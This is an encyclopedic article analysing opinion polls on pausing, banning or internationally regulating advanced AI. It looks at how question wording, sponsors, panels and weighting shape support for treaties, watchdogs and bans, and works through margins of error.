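# Public opinion polling on an international AI safety treaty

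## What the polls ask and how they are run

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States, Britain and a few other countries have asked people whether governments should slow, pause or ban the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and whether states should do so together. Campaigners for an international treaty cite the answers as a mandate. Sceptics think the same answers reflect a general liking for regulation, which weakens when pollsters offer a milder option or mention competition with China. To judge between these views, a reader has to know what each pollster asked, whom they asked and who wrote the questions.

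An international AI treaty would bind states to limit, pause or ban some development of advanced AI, or would create a body to oversee it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models had already exceeded. The coalition would also monitor training runs above 10²² operations, track AI chips and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say the political will for this does not yet exist.

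As of early December 2026, no binding treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not limit what developers may build. The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By October 2026, only the European Union had ratified it.

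Pollsters who ask about "a treaty" are asking about something with no agreed text, although diplomacy did speed up in the autumn of 2026. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their presidents agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, though neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In a speech the same month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage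 AI risks worldwide*). On 2 December, *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) still listed as unresolved what the limits would be, how anyone would measure them and who would monitor compliance.

### Five kinds of question

The questions fall into five kinds, and the headlines rarely keep them apart.

- Some measure worry about AI or its pace. YouGov (2026), an online polling company, asked American citizens how much it concerned them that AI might wipe out humanity.
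- Some propose a national pause or ban. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters agreed or disagreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.
- Some concern an international body. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked how much confidence Americans had in various actors, the UN among them, to manage AI "in the best interests of the public". That is a question about trust in a body which already exists; whether to create a new one is a further question.
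- Some concern a treaty or agreement between states. The mild version is the AI Policy Institute's item on coordinating with allies over AI standards. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic survey, has a harder one: whether the respondent's country "should work together with other countries to solve global problems" even at a cost to its sovereignty. It names a price, but the problems it refers to are global problems in general, AI or otherwise.
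- Some set AI safety against another goal, such as economic opportunity or leading China. The AI Policy Institute made voters choose between a policy focused on safety review and one focused on AI's opportunities.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which Americans rated how important it was for the government to keep AI under human control and, separately, to compete with China. Respondents could call both extremely important, so their ratings may not show which goal they would put first if the two conflicted.

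Answers to one kind of question do not carry over to another, even within a single survey. In YouGov's sample, 45% were very or somewhat concerned about human extinction from AI, while 75% wanted more regulation of it. At least 30% of the sample therefore wanted more regulation without being concerned about extinction. They presumably had jobs, fakes or privacy in mind, and a treaty against superintelligence would do little to address those concerns. Support can drop by a similar amount between domestic and international questions. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed with the statement about smarter-than-human AI, while 55% supported international coordination.

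A treaty also has downsides that a one-line question leaves out. Scher and colleagues write that their own draft forgoes useful AI capabilities, gives up the American technological lead, risks leaking sensitive information through inspections and burdens industry and financial markets. Many ban questions also contain some version of "until it is safe", and a yes to one of these doesn't show who the respondent thinks should judge safety. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, goes through the ways states might decide when the limits end (a fixed term, a council of experts, progress in safety research) and finds drawbacks in each.

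Two news reports from September 2026 show how easily different kinds of poll question can be confused. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A voter could consistently have given both answers, since the bill's ban applies to superintelligence and the CBS finding concerns AI development as a whole.

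### Who asks, and who pays

Three organisations whose polls recur in this debate have a stake in its outcome. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American group that argues for regulating advanced AI. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, organised the 2023 call for a pause. All three pay for polls and decide, or help decide, the wording. AIPI does the most work itself. For its June 2026 survey, it designed and ran the questionnaire and found respondents through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for online survey panels.

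YouGov publishes polls with its own questions and also sells access to its panel to clients. In July 2023, for instance, it polled 1,001 American voters for AIPI, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). YouGov collects the answers in both cases, so readers can't tell from the phrase "a YouGov poll" who wrote the questions.

The Pew Research Center, funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, writes its own questions and takes no position on policy. So does the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. RAND is a research institute that works largely on government contracts. University researchers also write their own questions, usually with grant funding. For example, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation that also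 finances work on AI risk, paid for the survey by Zhang and Dafoe.

A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has a stake in the result. AIPI's June 2026 survey found that voters prefer safety standards to an outright ban, which does not help anyone campaigning for the ban. A sponsor is more likely to influence which questions are asked and which results are promoted. This is a real concern because wording affects answers. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review of the field by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, concluded that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Question order can also matter, and readers often cannot check it. In its spring 2026 document, YouGov notes that it asked 55 further questions that it did not report.

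### Panels, weights and voters

Most of these polls, including those by AIPI and YouGov, use opt-in panels, which are pools of people who volunteered to take online surveys. Pew and AP-NORC use probability panels. They draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live there, so nearly everyone in the country has a known chance of being invited. Many people decline, so a probability panel is not a perfect cross-section either, but its organisers can at least say how people came to be in it.

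Both types need weighting. If young adults make up a fifth of the population but a tenth of the sample, the pollster counts each of them twice. AIPI weighted its June 2026 sample on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. YouGov used a longer list that included region, party identification and voter registration. Its weights ranged from 0.051 to 5.017, so the person with the highest weight counted almost a hundred times as much as the person with the lowest.

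Weighting can correct only for the traits it includes. A person who fills in online surveys probably spends more time online than a neighbour of the same age, education and vote, and may well have more experience of AI tools. It is hard to guess which way this skews the results. Dreksler and colleagues report that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can be more worried about particular risks. AIPI answers general doubts about opt-in panels with a 2023 validation exercise, in which YouGov repeated a set of AIPI's questions with identical wording and got nearly the same results. This offers some reassurance about AIPI's supplier, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the exercise does not settle whether such panels match the public.

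Pollsters also survey different populations. AIPI interviews "likely voters", people a pollster expects to vote in the next election, usually based on what they say about their past voting and current plans. YouGov's poll covered adult citizens, and AP-NORC's covered adults. Likely voters tend to be older than adults in general, and concern about AI rises steeply with age in AIPI's data, so reported worry may be somewhat higher among likely voters than among all adults.

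Pollsters publish results as toplines, which give each question's wording and the overall percentages, and crosstabs, which break the percentages down by group. In YouGov's toplines, 48% wanted AI "much more regulated"; the crosstabs show 57% among people over 65 and 39% among those aged 30 to 44. A poll without toplines is hard to use because readers can't tell which of the five kinds of question produced the headline. AP-NORC links to its topline and methodology from the summary page. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), for example, links to both for the autumn 2026 poll.

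### A margin of error, worked through

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone is likely to move a result. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level, it is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share who give an answer and n the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, and pollsters normally quote that case. For 1,007 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007) = 0.031, or ±3.1 points. AIPI interviewed 1,007 people and reports ±4.2.

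Weighting probably explains the difference. If some respondents count for much more than others, the result depends more heavily on a smaller group, so chance affects it more. A standard correction multiplies the simple margin by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights and their average is 1. YouGov reports 1,099 respondents, which gives a simple margin of 2.96 points, and weights with a standard deviation of 0.809. The corrected margin is 2.96 × √(1 + 0.809²) = 3.8 points, which matches the margin YouGov reports.

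AIPI's report doesn't give the standard deviation of its weights, but it can be estimated from the margin of error. Dividing the published margin of 4.2 points by 3.09, the margin for a simple random sample of 1,007, gives 1.36, and the square of that is 1.85. If AIPI used the same correction as YouGov, its weights had a standard deviation of about 0.92, larger than YouGov's, and its 1,007 respondents gave about as much precision as 544 randomly chosen ones (1,007 / 1.85). The raw sample therefore needed a good deal of adjusting to resemble the electorate. AIPI deserves credit for publishing the larger margin instead of ±3.1.

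A margin of error of ±4 points hardly matters when a result is 80 to 10, but sampling error matters more in results for subgroups. AIPI's sample included about 339 Republicans, and the same calculation gives them a margin of roughly ±7 points. A gap between two groups of that size has to reach about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These figures assume that a weighted opt-in sample behaves like a random one. No formula gives the error if it doesn't, or the error from a badly worded question.

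### From the 2018 survey to the pause letter

Researchers were polling the public on how to govern AI before the debate about pausing it began. In June 2018 Zhang and Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov, which drew a random target sample of the population and then picked panel members who matched it. Of those surveyed, 82% thought AI or robots should be "carefully managed". Respondents also rated how important it was for governments and companies to manage 13 problems, including an arms race between the United States and China, and on average they rated all 13 as important.

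Respondents rated one of the 13 problems, an AI failure that kills a tenth or more of humanity, as less important than a milder description of AI acting against its users' values. Zhang and Dafoe think people discounted the catastrophe because it seemed unlikely. Only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for tech companies, and the UN ranked near the bottom with the government. Even then, people could want AI managed carefully without trusting an international body to do it.

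That debate took off in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training any AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for six months. Within weeks, pollsters were asking people about the proposal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites about 60% support for the pause, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity.

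In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was short enough to reuse easily word for word. In the July 2023 YouGov poll for AIPI, 70% of voters agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that about 40% agreed when a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The two surveys differed in year, setting and respondents, any of which could have contributed to the 30-point gap. The statement does not call on states to sign any agreement.

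## The case that the public wants international limits on AI

Campaigners have their strongest evidence where pollsters have asked people about a specific international measure, though few pollsters have done so. YouGov did for ControlAI in October 2023, two weeks before Britain hosted the first summit of governments on AI safety. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 78% supported a global watchdog to regulate AI, with 8% against, and 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI.

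Among people who voted to leave the European Union, 81% supported the watchdog and 69% supported the treaty, compared with 85% and 60% of those who voted to remain. The Leave voters' support makes the result more impressive because it probably did not come from a fondness for international institutions.

The 60% figure for the treaty needs some care, though, because ControlAI's summary paraphrases the questions and doesn't give the share who opposed the treaty. The summary also reports that 60% thought public policy should prevent superhuman AI outright, so both figures may come from a single question. Since 78% wanted the watchdog, at least 18% of the sample wanted an international regulator without backing a treaty ban.

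A search found no other polls with a yes-or-no question on a treaty to limit or ban advanced AI, so the rest of the campaigners' case relies on questions about related topics.

### A global ban and an international agency

The Sentience Institute, an American research non-profit, came close to asking about a treaty in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Between May and July 2023, 1,099 US adults rated their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One statement was in support of a "global ban on data centers" large enough to train AI smarter than humans (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). The Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 64% agreed.

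This proposal is stricter than most that pollsters have tested, and it resembles what a real treaty would contain. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits computation and tracks chips, both of which amount to controlling large data centres. The answers are also consistent with one another, which they would not be if people had answered at random. Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for bans on advanced AI. After controlling for demographics and trust, they found that a one standard deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with a 0.59 standard deviation increase in support.

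But some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and the AIMS survey shows by how much. In it, 71% agreed with a statement favouring government regulation that slows AI down, and 37% agreed with a statement opposing such regulation. Consistent answers would add up to at most 100%, but these add up to 108%. If reversing the data-centre statement lowered support by the same 8 points, support would be about 56%, a smaller majority. The average answer was 4.64 on a scale where 4 is neutral.

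The Sentience Institute also reports 71% support for a global ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% for one on robot-human hybrids, neither of which the survey defined. Some of the 64% may therefore come from a general unease about strange technology, a possibility the Sentience Institute raises about the bans on hybrids and enhancement. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the main paper on the survey, reports that support for banning technologies related to AI sentience had grown since 2021.

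Not all campaigners want to act on data centres, either. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour say they do not support a ban on building new ones in the United States, because it would not directly address the risk. They want a prohibition on superintelligence itself.

The best single result for the campaigners probably comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. The programme gives respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides before asking for a decision, and experts from each side review the material beforehand. In February 2024 it asked 3,610 registered voters about a proposed international agency for large AI projects, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would write standards for large-scale AI and have authority to inspect whether developers met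 them. *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that 77% were in favour, including 71% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

The sample was large, the proposed body was named and had real powers, and respondents had just read the case against it. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, including that international agencies may abuse their power. But the proposal sets no limit on AI, so a voter could support inspectors while expecting companies to build superintelligence under their supervision. The result is direct evidence of support for an oversight body and only weak evidence of support for a pause or ban.

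The Maryland result is also in tension with a newer one. When Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose in May 2026, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% preferred that it act independently. The Maryland survey had asked voters to judge a specific agency on its merits, whereas Fox News asked about coordination in general and offered a patriotic-sounding alternative. The polls were also two years apart. Still, a campaigner who cites the 77% should also mention the 51%.

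### A weapons treaty, with the arguments included

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults about a treaty that would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that can fire without a human making the decision. The respondents came from opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9%. The program's report, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes the full questionnaire, which shows what respondents read before they answered.

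They began with a briefing on the treaty. Militaries already use AI to find and lock onto targets. Weapons that also decide when to fire would let an army deploy thousands at once without thousands of operators, but they might hit civilians. The treaty would ban such weapons by requiring a human to decide on each shot. Member states would disclose how their weapons use AI, a UN agency would inspect those weapons, and states outside the treaty would come under pressure to adopt the ban.

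Respondents then rated four arguments in turn:

- For the treaty: fully autonomous weapons are too risky, since a swarm of drones could kill thousands of people in a city. 81% found this convincing.
- Against: AI would be more accurate than soldiers and keep them out of danger, and countries that refused to sign or cheated would gain an advantage. 60% found this convincing.
- Against: existing treaties already forbid weapons that kill indiscriminately. 64% found this convincing.
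- For: nobody can know how such weapons will behave until armies use them in war. 74% found this convincing.

Respondents then rated the treaty from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable". Two thirds (66%) rated it above 5, 18% rated it exactly 5 and 16% rated it lower. In the final question, 74% favoured the treaty and 26% opposed it, so at least 8 percentage points of the support came from people who had rated it no better than "just tolerable".

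In the final vote, only 26% of respondents opposed the treaty, although 60% had found the argument about cheats and non-signatories convincing. At least 34% therefore found the argument convincing and backed the treaty anyway. Opponents of a treaty on advanced AI rely heavily on the same argument.

Support for the weapons treaty fell 7 points from 81% in the 2024 survey, more than sampling error would easily explain. The 2024 survey sampled registered voters and the 2025 survey sampled all adults, which could account for part of the fall. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because support for other measures held up better across the same change. Support for testing AI programs before release went from 81% to 79%, support for government audits went from 77% to 78%, and support for banning deepfakes in political advertising fell 4 points.

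Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is only indirect evidence of support for an AI treaty. A weapons treaty would leave companies free to train any model they liked. The harm from autonomous weapons is easy to picture and most people already have views about machines that kill, while superintelligence is unfamiliar and its dangers are disputed. A weapons ban falls on armed forces, but limits on frontier AI would affect tools that people use at work and companies in which they hold shares. Two narrower findings do carry over to an AI treaty and are still useful. Most respondents accepted UN inspections of their own country's military, and hearing about cheats did not put most of them off.

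### Bans and pauses at home

Most of the high support figures that campaigners quote are for national measures, but there is a reasonable argument for using them. Someone who would accept a ban on their own country alone should prefer one that also binds rivals, since that removes the main drawback. On this view, support for an international ban should be at least as high as support for a national one.

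The argument works only for people who had a unilateral ban in mind. Many respondents may have assumed that other countries would stop too, or not thought about other countries at all. Unlike a national law, a treaty also involves concessions such as foreign inspectors and a loss of sovereignty. The nearly even Fox News result suggests that these matter to many Americans.

In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 60% support for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI, the same share that had backed a treaty to ban it fifteen months earlier. Milder measures, all of which Britain could adopt by itself, had more support: 87% supported a safety regime for AI development, 74% wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to become a regulator and 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence.

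In autumn 2025, the firm Bryson Gillette ran a more detailed survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute. Respondents first read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, with a note that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. That total includes the 30% in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) who said nobody should ever develop it, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it was safe.

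Sixty-four percent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI. But respondents judged each approach separately, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% backed both that and a pause. Regulation like that applied to software drew more support than the pause. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in June 2026 to choose between safety standards and a ban, 66% chose safety standards and 21% chose a ban.

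The Future of Life Institute's survey came closest to an international question when it asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national regulators very close behind. This suggests some openness to decisions above the national level, although a scientific organisation is not an agreement between states. But 59% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

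The most recent poll to find strong support came from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. In September 2026 it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, and Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. Majority support in every group is notable for a bill from two left-wing politicians, since voters often take their cue from a sponsor's party, but less so if the pollster left out the sponsors' names. The article does not make clear whether the names were included.

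### From poll to mandate

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper that Andrea Miotti of ControlAI first wrote for the 2023 summit, relies on polls to claim "strong support among the British and American public" for three proposals. A multinational consortium would be the only organization in the world allowed to work on the most advanced AI. A global cap would prohibit anyone else from training a system with more than 10²⁴ operations. Companies working below the cap, but above a lower threshold, would have to prove their systems safe before building them.

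None of the paper's polling figures comes from a question about a consortium, a cap on computation or proof of safety. The closest is the 78% support for a global watchdog. The others concern the chance of a catastrophe, distrust of technology executives and the wish for slower AI development. Some people who want to stop superhuman AI might well object to the consortium, because it could build such AI once its researchers and world leaders were satisfied that this was safe. The paper leaves out the 60% support for a treaty, which would have been more relevant than most of the figures it uses.

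Sources differ on one of those numbers. Miotti, citing the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), writes that 82% of Americans prefer slowing down AI development and 8% prefer speeding it up. AIPI's home page and the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* have the same figures, but the press release for AIPI's first poll, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, has 72% to 8%.

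*US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of existing surveys by the research group AI Impacts, lists two separate AIPI questions. After reading brief arguments, 82% of respondents chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. On a plainer question, 72% said that "we should slow down the development and deployment" of AI, and 12% wanted to speed it up. The press release seems to have paired the 72% from one question with the 8% from the other.

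The right result to quote for slowing down is 72% to 12%. The 82% measures a weaker view, because a person can want AI companies to proceed carefully and still think the current pace is acceptable. The ten-point difference doesn't change the overall picture, but it shows how a poll question's wording can get lost when the result is repeated on a home page and then in a policy paper.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence gives public opinion a more formal role, as one of the conditions for lifting a ban. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes the statement as calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition makes polling part of the policy, but the quoted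 passage does not specify how much support is enough, or whether the public of one country can give it on behalf of the rest.

The Future of Life Institute released its survey of 2,000 Americans alongside the statement. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complains that AI developers have not asked humanity for its view. He says that the institute did ask, and that "they think it’s unacceptable". The claim is fair for the United States, where only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, but it goes too far as a claim about humanity. The survey question was also about when development should happen, and did not mention a law or treaty to stop it.

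A later poll used wording much closer to the statement's. For *AI Principles* (2026), 1,004 likely American voters rated the principle that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. 45% agreed strongly and 24% somewhat, while 9% disagreed. Another 24% were not sure, compared with 14% on the principle that humanity must remain in control of AI. The respondents had already worked through six pairs of opposing statements about AI, which may have made them more cautious. Even so, this is good evidence that the American public likes the statement, although the statement contains no international element.

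*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two of whose authors work at the Future of Life Institute, cites the 64% from the earlier survey as evidence that the proposed moratorium has broad support "at the level of desirability". The paper treats feasibility as a separate problem and quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which objects that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The survey question behind the 64% was about whether AI is safe, not about what rivals do, so the result doesn't answer this objection.

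The Sanders–Casar bill combines the national and international demands. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the pause would last until a new federal agency had written safety rules, while the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. People who violated either could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls to stop superintelligence worldwide.

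The 68% probably did not knowingly endorse the bill's foreign policy. Common Dreams describes the proposal that Data for Progress put to voters as a temporary pause and a permanent prohibition, and mentions neither international agreements nor prison sentences. The article does not print the exact question, so we can't be sure what voters were told. If its description is accurate, the poll shows support for the bill's main domestic measures but does not directly measure support for its foreign policy.

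ControlAI's use of its January 2025 poll is better supported. The group claims a "public mandate" for targeted British regulation of the most capable systems, and YouGov had asked about British regulation. Its 2023 claim of a mandate for international regulation was also fair regarding the watchdog. A majority supported the treaty too, but only one question asked about it, and the exact wording of that question matters a good deal.

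### How politicians have responded

American politicians have mostly avoided the issue. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders' call for AI companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None embraced it, only one answered directly, and about half did not respond. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising the idea, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?"

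The same politicians, and many Republicans, have moved quickly on data centres. Axios cites a Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Candidates of both parties have since called for moratoriums, and New York has passed a one-year halt on the largest sites. The majority against local data centres is about as large as the majority for the Sanders–Casar bill. Politicians have probably moved faster on data centres because each one affects particular voters, who know where it will be built and what it may do to their electricity bills. Sanders was also the first of these politicians to take up data centres. Most Democrats who were asked about a data-centre moratorium in late 2025 rejected it, so their present silence on a pause may not last.

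The gap between opinion and policy has lasted longer on autonomous weapons. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the US government opposed a ban and had been developing such weapons since 2023, although large majorities favoured a treaty in both surveys. The American and Chinese presidents' November 2026 agreement on military AI falls well short of the treaty described to respondents, which included disclosure rules and UN inspectors.

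## The case that support depends on how the question is put

Sceptics accept that most people want AI controlled but doubt that the public has settled on a particular method. In their view, respondents approve whichever form of control the question offers, so a majority for a ban or a treaty may only mean that the pollster offered nothing milder.

The best evidence for this comes from the June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), even though AIPI itself wants advanced AI regulated. Likely voters chose between three policies, two at a time. The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

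- No regulation: developers would face no new rules, and all responsibility for illegal activity would fall on users.
- A ban: building AI systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until more research proved that they would be safe.
- Standards: companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, with guardrails to stop people using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI evading human control.

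AIPI asked parallel questions about allowing data centres in the respondent's own community. In the results below, the remaining respondents were unsure.

| Choice offered | More powerful AI | Local data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 73% to 6% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 57% to 21% |
| Standards or ban | 66% to 21% | 47% to 38% |

### What the pairings imply

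As a group, the voters ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The three results for AI didn't have to fit a single ranking, since a confused public might have preferred standards to the ban and the ban to no regulation, but no regulation to standards.

According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the whole sample answered all three questions, so we can calculate the minimum overlap between the answers. Of the voters polled, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, and 66% chose standards over the ban. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of voters did both and favored the ban only as a fallback. Only 21% chose the ban over standards, so at least two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it when standards were the alternative.

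AIPI reads the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". That seems right, but the 21% probably understates how many people would prefer a ban on superintelligence to standards. The ban in AIPI's question is much broader than what ControlAI, for example, asks for, because it would stop the next ordinary chatbot as well as superintelligence. The standards option includes guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone knows how to build such guardrails, and a voter who assumes they will work has little reason to want a ban as well.

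In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Since 66% chose standards over the ban, at least 48% must have given both answers. They may have assumed that the standards would include this condition, which would make their answers consistent. Some of the 66% who count as opponents of a ban may therefore support a policy that campaigners would call a ban.

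AIPI also describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". But in these three pairings, voters read only descriptions of the policies, with no arguments about cost or competition. The results are good evidence of how people rank the options at first sight, but weaker evidence of how they would rank them after a debate.

Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from no rules to guardrails, although AIPI worded the ban identically both times. That 19-point drop is less than half the 42-point drop for the ban on more powerful AI. Democrats split evenly between the data-centre ban and guardrails, at 44% each, and only Republicans clearly preferred guardrails. The drop was probably smaller because the guardrails covered safety, security, transparency and jobs, which would not help someone worried about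 noise or electricity bills. A ban seems to keep more of its support when it deals with a harm that the milder option does not address. A treaty might keep its support for the same reason, if people believed that national standards could not protect them from AI built abroad.

In the September 2026 CBS News poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which suggests a similar preference for the middle option. Most of them also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so fear of uncontrolled AI is evidently not enough to make someone want AI development to end.

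### International coordination

The item AIPI labels "Coordinate with allies on standards" in its chart of party differences drew 55% support and 26% opposition. That was the lowest support and the highest opposition among the survey's eight questions that gave both sides' arguments before asking for support or opposition. By comparison, mandatory safety tests before release drew 71% support and 13% opposition.

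The wording in the AI Policy Institute's toplines differs from the label. The institute asked voters whether they supported the United States "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI", after an introduction that compared the idea to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. Allies appear only in the supporters' argument. The opponents' argument includes a warning that China would carry on without restrictions, so many respondents probably pictured an agreement that China had not joined.

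A treaty that bound China would meet that objection, but it would also require much more of the United States than shared standards do. The 55% could therefore underestimate or overestimate support for a treaty, and the survey doesn't show which.

Greater worry about AI does not always come with greater support for international coordination. Women were more likely than men to say they were more concerned than excited about AI (65% against 47%) and to choose the ban over no regulation (68% against 58%). But only 48% of women supported international coordination, compared with 62% of men, mostly because more women were unsure.

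Among Democrats 55% supported coordination, among Republicans 49% and among independents 60%. The AI Policy Institute interviewed 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Their margins of error are about ±7.0 and ±7.2 points, so the margin for the difference between them is

√(7.0² + 7.2²) ≈ 10 points

so chance could easily produce a gap of 6. This is not evidence that the parties agree, because a survey with groups this small would usually fail to detect a real gap of 6 points.

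AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible" and names export controls as the widest gap in the study, at 11 points. But in its own toplines, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban over no regulation, a 17-point gap that is too large to put down to chance. Republicans and Democrats in this survey gave similar answers about standards, but noticeably less similar answers about prohibition.

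### The six-month pause in different words

The AIPI questions changed the alternative. In 2023 several pollsters instead asked about the same proposal, the six-month pause from the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and changed the arguments around it.

YouGov ran the first poll in early April, surveying 20,810 American adults. It told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". Some readers criticised the poll, and YouGov ran another with 1,000 citizens, randomly giving each person one of three versions. One had no arguments, one repeated the original wording, and one added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits.

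The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey then repeated YouGov's original question and added a version that presented the critics' view, as described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, tried to make the question less leading. It told 2,444 adults that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, omitting the figure of 1,000, and that others disagreed.

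| Poll | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Supporters' | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | None | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | Supporters' | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | Both sides' | 60% | 20% |
| AIMS | Supporters' | 69% | not given |
| AIMS | Critics' | 66% | not given |
| Rethink Priorities | Both sides', toned down | 51% | 25% |

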